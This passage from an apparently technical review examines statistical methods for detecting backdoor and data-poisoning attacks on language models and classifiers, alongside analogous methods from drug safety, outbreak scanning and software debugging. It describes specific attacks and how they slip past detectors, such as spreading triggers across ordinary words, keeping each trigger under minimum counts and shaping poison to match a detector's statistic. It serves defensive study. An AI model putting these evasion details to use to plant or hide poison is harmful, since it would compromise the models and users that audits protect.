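An influence score or a similarity between two directions has no known distribution under the null hypothesis, so it has no p-value. Removing the top 10% of a ranking discards examples even when the data are clean. The datamodel search, for instance, would remove 5,000 images from an unpoisoned copy of CIFAR-10.

The auditor can calibrate the test because they know exactly how the examples were randomly assigned to runs. To test one example, the auditor can redraw its column many times at the same inclusion rates, keeping everything else fixed, and count how often a redrawn column is as strongly associated with the outcome as the real one. The knockoff columns apply the same principle to all the examples at once. A small p-value means that the example affects the behaviour, but clean examples can affect it too.

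A single trained model doesn't provide the randomness that retraining on random subsets does. The auditor could instead compare each suspect example's score with those of trusted examples. The p-value is then the share of trusted examples that score at least as high, counting the suspect example as one of them. With *m* trusted examples, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(*m* + 1), so the auditor needs about 400,000 trusted examples to reach the Bonferroni cut-off for 20,000 suspect ones. The trusted examples must also resemble the clean part of the suspect data. If they included no refusals of toxic requests, the refusals in the suspect set could look like poison.

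### The auditor has to choose a behaviour

Most of these methods also require the auditor to know which behaviour to explain, and an auditor who only suspects a backdoor does not know this. Lin and colleagues started from a misclassified image with the trigger on it, and Xiao and Aranguri built their direction from 150 prompts they had selected because the model misbehaved on them.

The datamodel search avoids this by testing every training example, but it relies on labels to define the outcome. Xiao and Aranguri instead took random prompts from real users, recorded how the last training stage had changed the model's answer to each, and clustered the prompts and training pairs by how well their directions matched. The clusters included putting titles in bold, giving longer replies to greetings, and complying with harmful requests that contained detailed instructions. This worked because ordinary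 users often add formatting instructions. A random sample of user prompts would almost never contain an attacker's secret keyword, so the clustering would have no change in the model's answers to detect.

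## Attacks that leave little association to find

When an association test flags nothing, the training set may be clean, or it may contain an association that the auditor's table can't represent. A working attack must change the data in a way that affects the model, because training on unchanged data would produce the same model, apart from random variation. But a test covers only the features and outcome the auditor chose to record, and the change may involve neither.

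Any outcome based on language would have missed the number lists of Clarke and colleagues, since none of them contained a German word. Features can miss an attack too. In *PoisonForge* (2026), ten poisoned examples taught language models to mention years from a list of 56 when given a particular task. The examples contained seven different years, but the trained models produced 39 on average, and 82% of the years in their output did not appear in the poisoned examples. An auditor who searched the training set for a year that the deployed model had produced would usually find no poisoned example.

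### A label association spread over ordinary words

*BITE* (Gupta, Yan and Ren, 2022) attacks text classifiers by spreading the trigger across several ordinary words instead of relying on one. The poisoned film reviews read fairly naturally and most are correctly labelled, but words such as "just", "really", "and", "even" and "film" occur more often in positive sentences than they did before the attack. A classifier trained on these reviews can then label a negative review as positive if it contains several of those words.

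The attack succeeded on 62.8% of negative test sentences after BERT was fine-tuned on a 6,920-sentence version of SST-2 with 1% of the sentences (69) poisoned. With the same amount of poison, a paraphrase attack succeeded on 30.9%, and an attack that imitated the style of the Bible succeeded on 17.0%. Accuracy on clean sentences didn't fall.

A made-up example shows why a test of single words has trouble here. Suppose there are 30 trigger words, and a clean sentence contains two of them on average. Suppose also that 5% of the sentences, or 346, are poisoned, and each contains five extra trigger words. For each trigger word, the poisoning adds about 58 sentences labeled positive that contain it, on top of the 460 or so sentences that would contain it anyway. This gives the word a *z* of about 2.5, while the Bonferroni cut-off for 50,000 words is nearly twice that.

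Gupta and colleagues tested a *z*-score screen with a much lower cut-off of 3, and deleted the flagged words instead of discarding the sentences. At a poisoning rate of 5%, this reduced attack success from 66.2% to 56.7%, while the five existing defences they tried reduced it by at most 5.9 points. One of the five, which looks for unusual internal representations, made no difference. Gupta and colleagues suggest that poisoned examples stand out in a model's representations only when their labels are wrong.

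A group test could do much better if the auditor had the right group. In the example with 30 words, a burden test that counts the trigger words in each sentence has a *z* of about 12. With 1% poison, that *z* falls to 2.8, but the feature "contains at least six of the 30 words" still has a *z* of about 4.5, because few clean sentences contain that many.

Finding the group is the hard part. The words have little in common except that they fit into almost any sentence, so grouping by part of speech might be reasonable. The auditor could also pick the words with the highest *z*-scores in one half of the data and test them as a group in the other half, which keeps the p-value valid. SKAT's usual weights would be a poor choice because they are about 0.0001 for a word that occurs in 40% of sentences and 25 for a very rare one.

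Even with the right group, a significant result would mean little by itself, because many ordinary words are associated with a label in clean data and this attack builds on such associations. The test would need trusted reviews to show how strong the associations normally are. The attacker needs similar information. When Gupta and colleagues chose trigger words without access to the rest of the training set, attack success at 1% poison dropped from 62.8% to 32.3%.

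### Answers that never mention their subject

The poisoned data in *Phantom Transfer* contain no trigger or labels. A defender would see short, correct answers to everyday requests, such as "A software intermediary" to explain what an API is. The model that wrote the answers was told to be concise and to love a particular subject (Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom). Filters then removed every answer that seemed to refer to that subject.

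Models fine-tuned on the remaining answers often named that subject when asked for their favourite religion, leader or country. Models trained on answers written without the instruction to love the subject almost never did. The preference also passed between unrelated models, for example from Google's Gemma 3 to OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

The researchers tried 11 ways of cleaning the data before training, including a control that removed examples at random. Some used information that no real auditor would have. One word-frequency filter compared the data with clean answers from the same model, one language-model judge received a full description of the attack, and a classifier was trained on examples of the poison. The table gives the percentage of questions that GPT-4.1 Mini answered by naming the attacker's subject after training on the cleaned data.

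| Defence | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random removal of 10% | 66 | 78 | 59 | 36 |
| Word frequency, ordinary reference | 72 | 84 | 59 | 36 |
| Word frequency, clean copy as reference | 68 | 84 | 57 | 34 |
| Judge without details of the attack | 74 | 62 | 47 | 34 |
| Judge with full details | 46 | 68 | 55 | 32 |
| Paraphrase of every answer | 32 | 24 | 22 | 52 |
| Isolation forest (an outlier detector) | 50 | 68 | 76 | 32 |
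| Spectral signatures | 72 | 78 | 65 | 36 |
| Activation clustering | 56 | 64 | 49 | 30 |
| SPECTRE | 56 | 82 | 57 | 36 |
| Classifier trained on the poison | 34 | 56 | 0 | 36 |

Paraphrasing at least halved the rate for three of the subjects but raised it for the UK. The word-frequency filters flagged 4% to 5% of the poisoned answers, hardly more than the 3.6% of clean answers that the ordinary version flagged.

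However, these data sets were entirely poisoned, so the table is less informative than it looks. Filtering out some of the answers leaves a smaller data set that is still entirely poisoned. Activation clustering and spectral signatures look for a minority that differs from a clean majority, but these data sets had no clean majority. The low detection rates of the word-frequency filters and the judges are better evidence, because those methods don't depend on clean examples in the suspect set.

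### A signal in the average

The classifier trained on the poison sorted answers into five classes, one for each subject and one for clean answers. It was right about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. A single answer therefore provides very little evidence, but many answers together can provide strong evidence. Suppose the classifier assigns 30% of pro-Reagan answers and 20% of clean ones to the Reagan class. Among 1,000 pro-Reagan answers, it would put about 300 in that class, where 200 would be expected if the answers were clean. The difference is about 8 standard deviations.

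In *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, Jürß and Liò (2026) found such a signal without training on the poison. They computed an embedding of each answer, subtracted the average embedding of clean models' answers to the same prompt, and averaged the differences over the whole data set. They then searched a large vocabulary for the 20 words or phrases closest to this average difference. For one pro-Catholicism data set, the closest words included "compassion", "dignity" and "spirituality".

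When the clean answers came from the model the attacker had used, at least one of the 20 closest terms was related to the true subject in 97% of cases. A term related to a wrong subject appeared in 7% of comparisons. With clean answers from other models, the figures were 57% and 11%, because differences in writing style between models obscured the signal. The method often finds a broad category, such as religion, and it doesn't show whether the data favour or oppose the subject.

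This works for the same reason as pooling. Suppose the poison shifts each answer's embedding by 0.05 standard deviations in some direction. Nobody could detect that shift in one answer, but across 50,000 answers the average moves by 11 times its standard error. If only 1% of the answers are poisoned, the average moves by 0.1 standard errors, which is too little to detect. Jürß and Liò tested only fully poisoned data sets. Their method identifies a suspicious data set but not the poisoned answers within it, so an auditor might apply it to each supplier's contribution separately.

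### When the share matters and when the count does

The attack in *Phantom Transfer* also weakens as the poisoned share of the data falls. Two training sets that were both 40% poisoned, one with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean answers and the other with 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean, had about the same effect. Souly and colleagues found that their backdoors depended instead on the number of poisoned examples.

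A likely explanation is that the clean data counteract only one of the two attacks. Clean documents never contain the secret keyword, so they don't train the model to change its response to it. But a general bias towards Catholicism can affect any open-ended answer, so every clean answer to an open-ended prompt trains the model back towards neutrality.

A theoretical result fits this explanation. In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021), Manoj and Blum consider classifiers for which the trigger uses a feature that is always zero in clean data. They prove that the number of poisoned examples sufficient for a backdoor doesn't depend on the number of clean examples, so the poisoned share can be arbitrarily small.

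The explanation is probably incomplete. Souly and colleagues found that further training on only clean data could weaken their language-switching backdoor, even though that data didn't contain the trigger. They suggest a model needs a certain number of consecutive updates that include poison. The comparison in *Phantom Transfer* also covers only a twofold range of sizes, in small fine-tuning sets.

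If the explanation is broadly right, an attacker who wants to shift a model's general attitudes has to supply a large part of the data, and that much poison moves averages and is easier to trace to a source. A secret trigger needs few examples but has to recur in some form, which gives the auditor a feature to test. *Phantom Transfer* also describes an attack that combines the two, in which half of a 50,000-example set made models favour Catholicism when the prompt mentioned Reagan. Neither filtering by the fully informed judge nor paraphrasing removed it, and the paper does not compare share and count for this version.

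### Poison in ordinary prose

Hu and colleagues argue that filters would struggle with the poisoned documents they added to pretraining data, partly because a filter would have to catch almost all of them. Their main experiments used about 500,000 poisoned documents. Removing 99.5% of them would still leave 2,500, which was enough for a weak backdoor.

The most effective documents also look like normal technical writing. They mention the link between trigger and command in passing, for instance in a commit message, and don't imitate an agent's conversation. One trigger is an ordinary string, a company name inside a file path, so it has no strange sequence of characters to find. Hu and colleagues argue that this leaves little for signature-based or anomaly-based filters to detect, but they base this on the design of the poison, not on filtering experiments.

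Testing the finished model without the trigger does not reveal the poisoning either. The poisoned models' average benchmark scores were within one point of those of the unpoisoned models. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend checking an agent's commands before they run.

An association test might do better than this suggests. The documents pair the trigger with a command that contains a fixed web address, and it is unusual for one address to recur in thousands of otherwise unrelated documents. An auditor who used "contains a command that downloads and runs a script" as the outcome would probably find a strong association with the company name in file paths, but it is hard to think of that outcome beforehand.

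### Triggers that look like natural features

Some researchers argue that no choice of features can remove certain limits on detection. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj and colleagues support this argument with an experiment on ImageNet photographs. They pasted hats onto pictures of cats and left the labels unchanged. The trained model then tended to classify any picture with an added hat as a cat. But an unpoisoned dataset could plausibly contain cats in hats too.

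An attacker may not need to change the training data. In unmodified ImageNet, a tennis ball is such a strong sign of the "tennis ball" class that adding a small one to a picture of a fish changes the model's answer. Deer antlers have a similar effect in CIFAR-10.

Any test uses only the data, so if an honest photographer and an attacker could produce the same data set, the test must give the same result for both. Whether a hat in the photos is a trigger depends on who put it there and why. Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that every defence has to assume something about the clean data or the attack, as their own datamodel search does.

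Association tests therefore can't establish intent, but an auditor may not need to. If a model labels any image containing a hat as a cat, someone could exploit that weakness whether or not it was planted, and the developer may want to correct it. The auditor can also use information from outside the data set. If all the images of cats in hats came from one new account in the same week, an innocent explanation becomes less likely.

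### An impossibility proof

*On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) formulates detection as a choice between two hypotheses. Either all *N* training examples come from a clean distribution, or each has a probability *γ* of coming from a backdoored one. A detector's error *α* is the average of its false-positive rate and its rate of missed attacks, so deciding by coin toss gives *α* = ½.

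They require the detector to work for every pair of clean and backdoored distributions whose total variation distance is at least 1 − *β*. This distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never produce the same example.

If infinitely many different examples are possible, no detector can guarantee an error below ½, even if it knows the clean distribution exactly. If the number of possible examples is a finite number *A*, the guarantee requires

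*N* ≥ ½ log(2*α*) + √(¼ log²(2*α*) + (*βA* − 1) log(1/(2*α*)))

For large *A*, the right-hand side is close to √(*βA* log(1/(2*α*))). With an error of 10% and *β* = 0.001, the minimum is about a billion examples for a well-known table of census records and 10³⁶⁹⁷ for images of the size used in CIFAR-10. For 20-word sentences from a vocabulary of 50,000 words, the same formula gives about 10⁴⁵.

The square root comes from the chance of seeing the same example twice. Suppose all sentences are equally likely in clean data, while the attacker draws from a secret, randomly chosen 0.1% of them. The distance between the two distributions is 0.999, but a poisoned sample looks exactly like a clean one until some sentence repeats. Singletons cause the same difficulty in association tests.

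That example also shows how broad a guarantee the theorem requires. The guarantee must cover such cases even though no model could learn a useful backdoor from a secret random subset of sentences, and real reviews are nothing like random strings of words. Pichler and colleagues state that detection can still work in specific scenarios, and that a detector needs assumptions about the data or the attack.

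Choosing features is one way to add an assumption. If the auditor records only whether a review contains a certain word and whether it is positive, *A* is 4. Pichler and colleagues also prove that a detector with error *α* exists whenever

*α* > 2*A* exp(−2*Nγ*²(1 − *β*)²/*A*²)

With 20,000 reviews, 5% poison and a trigger that never occurs in clean reviews, the right-hand side of the bound is about 0.015. The bound is loose, since it exceeds 1 with 250 poisoned reviews, even though an exact binomial test would easily detect them. Because of this simplification, the auditor can't detect any attack that leaves the four proportions unchanged.

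An attacker who knows what the auditor measures can try to make the poisoned data look normal on that measure. In a small simulation, Pichler and colleagues used a detector that reduced each of 150 data points to one number and compared the distribution of these numbers with the expected one. They altered about half of the points, including their labels, so that this distribution stayed the same. The classifier's decision boundary moved, but the test gave a p-value of 0.24.

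### Spare capacity and robust learning

A backdoor also requires a model that can learn it. Some inputs never occur in clean data. Manoj and Blum define a type of model's memorisation capacity as the largest number of separate sets of these inputs to which it can attach any labels while still classifying clean data correctly. For example, a linear classifier with a weight for each word has a spare weight for every word that clean reviews don't use. If the model has *d* dimensions and the clean data occupy only *s* of them, the capacity is at least *d* − *s*.

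Manoj and Blum prove that, in their framework, a backdoor is possible if and only if the model can memorise at least one set of inputs that the attacker's triggers can produce. Linear classifiers whose clean data fill the whole convex region of possible inputs have no spare capacity and can't be backdoored. Large neural networks presumably have plenty of spare capacity, although Manoj and Blum caution that their methods don't explain how neural networks generalise.

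Spare capacity makes an attack possible against a learner that simply fits its training data, but the same paper describes a way to detect the poison. Suppose the auditor knows that the trigger is a single added word, but not which one. The auditor trains a classifier that must give each review its correct label whatever word is added. The clean negative reviews require a negative review with "quincunx" added to be classified as negative, but the poisoned examples label such reviews positive. If no classifier can meet both requirements, the data set is suspect. In an experiment with handwritten digits, the training loss under this kind of requirement rose with the share of poisoned examples.

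Manoj and Blum also show that an algorithm for filtering out poison can be turned into one for learning a classifier that resists backdoors, and vice versa, as long as the poisoned share is below a limit (a third in one direction and a sixth in the other). A developer therefore can't avoid the difficulty of detection by switching to robust training.

These results assume that the auditor can list the possible triggers and that the poisoned labels are wrong. An attack that leaves labels unchanged creates no contradiction between the text and its label, because a favourable review that contains the trigger "quincunx" is correctly labelled positive.

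### The assumption behind each test

The theoretical limits apply to a detector that must work against every attack. A test built on a stated assumption can work when that assumption holds. The table lists the main assumptions.

| Type of test | Main assumption | Attack or condition that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Single features against labels | One recorded feature has enough carriers and a clear excess of one label | BITE, or a different trigger in each example |
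| Burden test | Most features in a group are triggers with the same effect | Triggers unrelated in spelling, meaning and source |
| SKAT | Each trigger has several carriers, and few common words dominate the group | Triggers that occur once |
| Kernel tests and MMD | Poisoned examples resemble one another and are numerous for the size of the data set | A few hundred documents in a pretraining corpus |
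| Average embedding against clean answers | Poison makes up much of the data set, and clean answers to the same prompts are available | A small poisoned share |
| Clusters in a model's representations | The model represents poisoned and clean examples differently | Triggered examples with correct labels, as in the attack by Tang and colleagues |
| Datamodel search | The trigger is the strongest feature in the random subsets | So much poison that single examples make no difference |
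| Retraining with a behaviour score | The auditor's prompts bring out the behaviour | A secret trigger |
| Robust training | The auditor can list the possible triggers, and poisoned labels are wrong | Unchanged-label attacks |

An attacker can find it hard to break several of these assumptions at once. If every poisoned example has its own trigger, single-feature tests and SKAT fail, but the model can then learn a general rule only if the triggers have something in common. An auditor who guesses what they have in common could expose them with a kernel or grouping that captures that similarity.

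## Similar methods in drug safety, disease surveillance and software debugging

Drug regulators, epidemiologists and programmers also search large tables for rare causes of an unwanted outcome. Their methods differ most in how they treat a cause that has occurred only a few times.

### Drug safety

Once a medicine is on sale, doctors and patients report suspected side effects to a regulator's database. Each row is a report, and the columns record the drugs a patient took and the adverse events that followed. The database doesn't show how many people took a drug without trouble, so analysts use disproportionality analysis, which compares reports with one another. They calculate how many reports would mention both a drug and an event if the two were unrelated, then look for pairs that occur together much more often than that.

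An auditor can put a phrase in place of the drug and a behaviour in place of the event. Suppose a phrase appears in 4 of a million documents, 1,000 documents show the behaviour, and all 4 carriers are among them. The expected overlap is 4 × 1,000 / 1,000,000 = 0.004, so the observed count is 1,000 times too high. But the ratio is also 1,000 for a phrase whose only carrier shows the behaviour. A common remedy is to add one half to the observed count *O* and the expected count *E*:

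score = log₂((*O* + ½) / (*E* + ½))

The score is 3.2 for the phrase with four carriers and 1.6 for the phrase with one. Zero means no association, and the added halves pull scores based on small counts towards zero. R Documentation's *Information component* also gives a 95% interval, using a gamma distribution with shape *O* + ½ and rate *E* + ½. Analysts usually flag a pair only if the lower end of the interval is above zero.

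| Carriers with the behaviour | Expected | Raw ratio | Shrunken score | Lower end of interval | Exact p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 0.001 | 1,000 | 1.6 | −2.2 | 10⁻³ |
| 2 of 2 | 0.002 | 1,000 | 2.3 | −0.3 | 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 of 3 | 0.003 | 1,000 | 2.8 | 0.7 | 10⁻⁹ |
| 4 of 4 | 0.004 | 1,000 | 3.2 | 1.4 | 10⁻¹² |
| 150 of 100,000 | 100 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 4 × 10⁻⁷ |

The interval therefore requires a count of at least three, however rare the behaviour is. (According to the R page, the count must exceed three, but by the page's formula three is enough when the expected count is below about 0.34.) An exact test has no fixed minimum count.

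The p-value measures how surprising a count is, and the score measures how strong the association is. The second and last rows have similar p-values, although the behaviour is 1,000 times as common as expected in one and only 1.5 times as common in the other. Norén, Hopstadius and Bate (2011) argue in *Shrinkage observed-to-expected ratios for robust and transparent large-scale pattern discovery* that this makes significance tests alone inadequate for large databases.

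Shrinkage also changes the ranking in the film-review example. "Excellent" had a *z* of 19 and "quincunx" only 4.5, but their shrunken scores are 0.68 and 0.97. This improvement is fragile, because ranking by the lower ends of the intervals puts "excellent" ahead again, at 0.58 against 0.26. Shrinkage is more useful for rare behaviours. When half of all reviews are positive, the number of positive reviews containing a word can be at most twice the expected number, so no score can exceed 1.

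### Why regulators accept losing some rare signals

The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017) gives workload as the main reason for minimum counts. Very low thresholds produce more alerts than assessors can investigate, and false alerts take time away from real ones. To reduce false alarms, the guideline recommends raising the minimum count rather than the threshold on the ratio, because a stricter ratio threshold could miss side effects that raise a risk only slightly.

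Candore, Monzon and colleagues (2021) give figures for this trade-off in the European database in *The Impact of Mandatory Reporting of Non‑Serious Safety Reports to EudraVigilance*. The agency's rule uses the reporting odds ratio, the odds of the event in reports that mention the drug divided by the odds in other reports. The lower end of the ratio's 95% interval must exceed 1 in at least one of five world regions. The rule also requires at least five reports, or three if the drug is under additional monitoring.

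Raising the minimum from three reports to five cut the number of alerts from 46,309 to 30,483, and the number that matched known side effects from 4,577 to 4,143. The stricter rule removed about 35 other alerts for every alert it removed that matched a known side effect. Some of those other alerts could have been real but unlisted side effects, although two assessors who reviewed 40 such alerts from a related comparison found nothing to follow up.

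A regulator can also wait for more evidence. If a drug really does cause a rare reaction, more reports will usually arrive, so ignoring the first one often only delays detection. Waiting doesn't help an auditor of a fixed training set, because the set gains no more carriers and the evidence about a singleton stays the same.

The guideline recommends a list of the most worrying events, called "designated medical events". Medicines are the usual cause of most events on the list. Assessors review reports of these events whatever the statistics show. An auditor could keep a similar list of outputs, such as commands that download and run a script, and read every example that contains one.

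The agency's rule doesn't correct for the number of pairs tested. If an auditor used the shrunken score in the same way, a phrase with 100 carriers would be flagged when three of them showed the behaviour. Among a million such harmless phrases, about 150 would be flagged by chance. Candore and colleagues saw the effect of volume when they added a large batch of reports to the database. The real reports increased alerts by 5.5%, but the same reports with drugs and events paired at random increased them by 4.4%.

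The drug safety guideline reports that no formal grouping of medical terms has worked better for detection than the individual terms, though it allows analysts to merge terms that a doctor couldn't tell apart for a single patient. By analogy, merging spelling variants is more promising than merging all words on one topic. It also reports that analysing regions or age groups separately improved both sensitivity and precision in large databases, but not necessarily in small ones, where the counts become too low.

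Analysts treat a flagged pair as a lead. According to *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*, the next steps are to check whether the side effect is already known and to read the reports. Some researchers also require several measures to agree. In *Real-world pharmacovigilance of drug-related bone metabolism disorders*, a signal had to pass four measures to count as "high-confidence". All four use the same table of counts, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among four independent tests would be.

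### Scan statistics in disease surveillance

Health agencies looking for outbreaks have counts of cases for each place and day, together with expected counts from the population or from past years. An outbreak can cover any cluster of neighbouring districts for any length of time, so analysts can't fix the groups in advance. A scan statistic instead calculates a score for every possible window and keeps the highest. If a window contains *c* of the *C* cases, and *c* is above the expected number *E*, a standard score is

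*c* ln(*c*/*E*) + (*C* − *c*) ln((*C* − *c*)/(*C* − *E*))

The analyst then simulates the search by scattering the *C* cases at random in proportion to the expected counts, scanning every window again and recording the highest score. After 999 repetitions, a real maximum higher than all the simulated ones has a p-value of 1/1,000. This p-value accounts for the search over all windows, including their overlaps, so it needs no Bonferroni correction.

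The scan would suit an auditor who wants to test time windows. A year of reviews contains 10,515 different windows of 1 to 30 days, and testing each separately would require a p-value cut-off of about 4.8 × 10⁻⁶. Estimating a p-value that small by shuffling labels takes more than 200,000 shuffles, whereas 999 are enough for the scan. The auditor would still have to shuffle labels within each source.

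The scan has no minimum count and no shrinkage, but the simulation has much the same effect. If each phrase's carriers form a window, the phrase with four carriers scores 23.6 and the phrase with one scores 5.9. Among 100,000 phrases with one carrier each, about 100 would have a carrier that shows the behaviour by chance, and each of those phrases would score 5.9. Almost every simulation therefore contains a score at least that high, so a phrase with one carrier can't be statistically significant.

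Subset scanning extends the search to groups that are not neighbours in space or time. *Identifying Audio Adversarial Examples via Anomalous Pattern Detection* (2020) uses it on a speech-recognition network to detect recordings altered to fool the system. The method runs clean recordings through the network and stores the activation of each node. For a new recording, each node's p-value is the share of clean recordings that activated it more strongly. The scan then looks for the subset of nodes whose excess of small p-values is least likely to arise by chance. In a network of 1,000 nodes, about 50 should have p-values below 0.05 by chance, so 90 would be suspicious. But the nodes are correlated, so the method has to compare the subset's score with the scores of clean recordings.

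That work looks for altered inputs to a finished model. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), a software library for defending models, likewise lists its subset-scanning detector separately from its poison detectors. An auditor could extend the scan to training data by searching over both examples and nodes for a group of examples with extreme activations at the same few nodes. Unlike spectral signatures, such a scan wouldn't need the poison to be the main source of variation. It would still need clean examples for the background, and the model would have to represent the poisoned examples differently from clean ones.

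### Statistical fault localisation

Programmers face a similar problem when a program crashes on some runs but not others. In statistical fault localisation, each row of the data is a run, each column is a condition in the code (such as whether a variable was negative), and the outcome is whether the run crashed. The method ranks the conditions by how strongly they are associated with crashes.

A raw failure rate can mislead, because some parts of the code run only after something has gone wrong. One family of methods therefore subtracts the failure rate of all runs that reached a line from the failure rate of runs in which the condition on that line was true. The same subtraction would help with the programming library names from the discussion of confounders. If 30% of answers about programming contain a system command, and 32% of those with a particular library name do, the difference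 is only two percentage points, although 32% is 32 times the rate for the whole data set.

Ranking by this increase alone favours conditions seen in very few failing runs, while ranking by the number of failing runs favours conditions that are true in many runs, whether or not they fail. A common compromise is the harmonic mean of the increase and log *F* / log *F*ₜ, where *F* is the number of failing runs in which the condition was true and *F*ₜ is the total number of failing runs. In the phrase example, four carriers out of four give a score of 0.33 and 100 out of 100 give 0.80. A single carrier gives zero because log 1 is zero.

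The ranking often lists many conditions that are symptoms of the same bug. To remove the repeats, the programmer takes the top condition, discards the runs in which it was true and ranks the conditions again on the remaining runs. The same procedure would help with the inserted sentence "I watched this movie", whose words all appear in the same poisoned reviews. Once the auditor sets aside the reviews containing the top word, the other words lose most of their association with the label, and a second, rarer trigger can rise in the ranking.

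### Delta debugging

A programmer can also repeat a failing run with parts of the input removed. Zeller, in *Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*, automated this with the delta debugging algorithm, which splits the input into chunks and tests smaller versions. If the program still fails on a smaller version, the algorithm continues with that version. Otherwise, it tries smaller chunks. In a case study, the Mozilla web browser crashed after 95 user actions on a page with 896 lines of HTML. The algorithm reduced the actions to three and the HTML to one line in 139 test runs.

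To do the same, a data auditor would have to retrain the model for every test. Lin and colleagues needed 108.5 seconds per run for their small image classifiers, and at that rate 139 runs would take about four hours. But *An Automated Testing and Debugging Toolkit for Gate-Level Logic Synthesis Applications* (2022) gives the worst case as *n*² + 3*n* tests for *n* items, or about 400 million training runs for 20,000 reviews. Zeller notes that the search is most efficient when the part that causes the failure is small.

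The result is "1-minimal", meaning that removing any single remaining item makes the failure disappear. This is less helpful for finding poison than for debugging a crash. Suppose, as before, that 20 examples are poisoned and any three are enough for the backdoor. Delta debugging would stop with three of them and miss the other 17. The auditor might recognise the trigger from those three or, failing that, could remove them and start again.

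*Debugging Machine Learning Tasks* (2016) raises the same difficulty for mislabelled data. Several wrong labels usually contribute to one error, and it isn't clear how delta debugging would search all their combinations. Training is also noisy, whereas a program that crashes on an input usually does so every time, so each test might need several training runs.

Another option is to look for the smallest set of examples whose removal changes the model's decision. In the earlier case with 20 poisoned examples, that set contains 18 of them, because the backdoor survives if three remain. *Model-Agnostic Explanations using Minimal Forcing Subsets* (2020) uses an approximate search for such sets. One test randomly flipped some labels in a training set of 3,317 emails, trained a simple spam classifier, and searched for the examples behind its confident mistakes. The method tended to find more of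 the wrong labels than the other methods tested, and correcting the labels it found gave the highest accuracy. However, random label errors are easier to find than a backdoor because they cause mistakes the auditor can see on ordinary emails.

### Group testing

Group testing finds a few bad items by testing many at once. For example, a laboratory can mix blood samples from several people and clear them all if the mixture tests negative. With 20,000 items and one bad one, 15 yes-or-no tests are enough, because each test can halve the number of suspects. With 20 bad items, any method needs at least 225 tests, because fewer tests could not distinguish all the possible sets of 20.

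Training on random subsets is a noisy form of group testing. In standard group testing, one bad item makes the whole pool positive, but a backdoor that needs three poisoned examples does not appear when a pool contains only one or two. A test is most informative when positive and negative results are about equally likely. With 20 poisoned examples and a threshold of three, this happens when each subset contains about 13% of the data.

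### Causes that adapt to the test

These fields mostly search for causes, such as viruses and software bugs, that don't change to avoid detection. An attacker who knows that the auditor ignores phrases with fewer than three carriers can put each phrase in only two documents. With 250 poisoned documents, this would take 125 phrases, and the shrunken score would flag none of them. The phrases would still need something in common for the backdoor to work.

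Of the three fields, drug safety comes closest to having adversaries, because lawsuits and publicity can produce a burst of reports about one drug. The European Medicines Agency can identify reports that come from litigation and leaves them out of its statistical screening, but poisoned examples have no label that would allow them to be excluded in the same way.

The simulated search and the repeated ranking also work well on training data because neither depends on why a cause is rare, but minimum counts work badly because the attacker can choose how often each trigger appears.

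## Running an audit and checking its result

A developer has trained a classifier on a million film reviews from many websites and wants to check them for poisoned examples. The audit has eight steps.

1. Remove duplicates and near-duplicates, and record how many copies there were and where they came from.
2. Write down the outcome, features, groups, test and cut-off before looking at any results.
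3. Run the test, using p-values that allow for differences between sources.
4. Correct for the number of features and groups tested.
5. Read the flagged reviews, mixed with unflagged ones from the same sources so that the reader judges both by the same standard.
6. Remove the reviews that look poisoned, along with any others that contain the suspected trigger.
7. Retrain the model on the remaining reviews.
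8. Measure the unwanted behaviour again, and rerun the test in case there is another trigger.

Removing duplicates can hide an attack. If an attacker posted the same poisoned review 250 times, deduplication leaves only one carrier, which no association test could flag. The missed attack does little harm to a model trained on the deduplicated reviews, since one copy is unlikely to plant a backdoor. But the existing model was trained on all 250 copies, so the auditor should read the most-copied reviews separately.

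The auditor has to plan the tests before seeing the results because a multiple-testing correction covers only the tests the auditor counts. Someone who tries five outcomes with three groupings each and reports the most striking result has run 15 analyses, even if the correction accounts for fewer.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* used such a plan, with the statistic and the criterion for success fixed in writing before the triggers for the main test were built. However, the layers to scan were chosen after experiments with an attacker who left the earliest layers untrained, so the method's success against that attacker is weaker evidence than its other results.

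### Shuffling labels within each source

The auditor can account for source when computing p-values by shuffling labels only among reviews from the same website. Each site keeps its number of positive reviews, but the shuffling breaks any link between words and labels within the site. Comparing each word's real score with the highest score any word gets in each shuffle corrects for the number of words tested, as with a scan statistic.

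For example, suppose half of all reviews are positive, but 80% of the reviews from one recommendation site are. A word appears in 20 reviews, all positive. Ten are from the recommendation site and ten are from a site where half the reviews are positive. Ignoring the source gives an uncorrected p-value of 0.5²⁰, or about 10⁻⁶. Accounting for the source gives 0.8¹⁰ × 0.5¹⁰, or about 10⁻⁴, which is about 100 times larger.

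If an attacker posts each poisoned review from a new account, shuffling labels within accounts provides no evidence about those reviews, because each one keeps its label. Shuffling within websites would avoid this. Finer divisions generally remove more confounding but also discard more evidence, so the choice belongs in the written plan. Even with shuffling within websites, words like "excellent" need their own background rates, because they occur with positive labels on every site.

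### Suspicious collections and suspicious documents

An audit can test a whole collection for problems or try to identify the documents responsible. *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (Niu, Ge and Huang, 2026) presents methods for both tasks, but they test whether a model's developer used certain documents in training, not whether those documents are poisoned. To detect poisoning, an auditor could use the same statistical steps with a different score.

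The framework splits each document into chunks and scores them by how well the model predicts them, since models tend to predict their training text better than other text. It compares each chunk's score with those of chunks from documents known not to be in the training set to get a p-value. It then combines each document's p-values using the Cauchy transformation from ACAT, so that one revealing passage can dominate a long document's score.

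Niu and colleagues calibrate the combined score against another set of documents that the model did not train on, as already described for comparing suspect examples with trusted ones. They don't use the score's theoretical distribution because chunks from the same document are not independent.

To test the collection as a whole, they compare its document scores with the calibration scores. The test works like the MMD but uses distances between scores instead of similarities.

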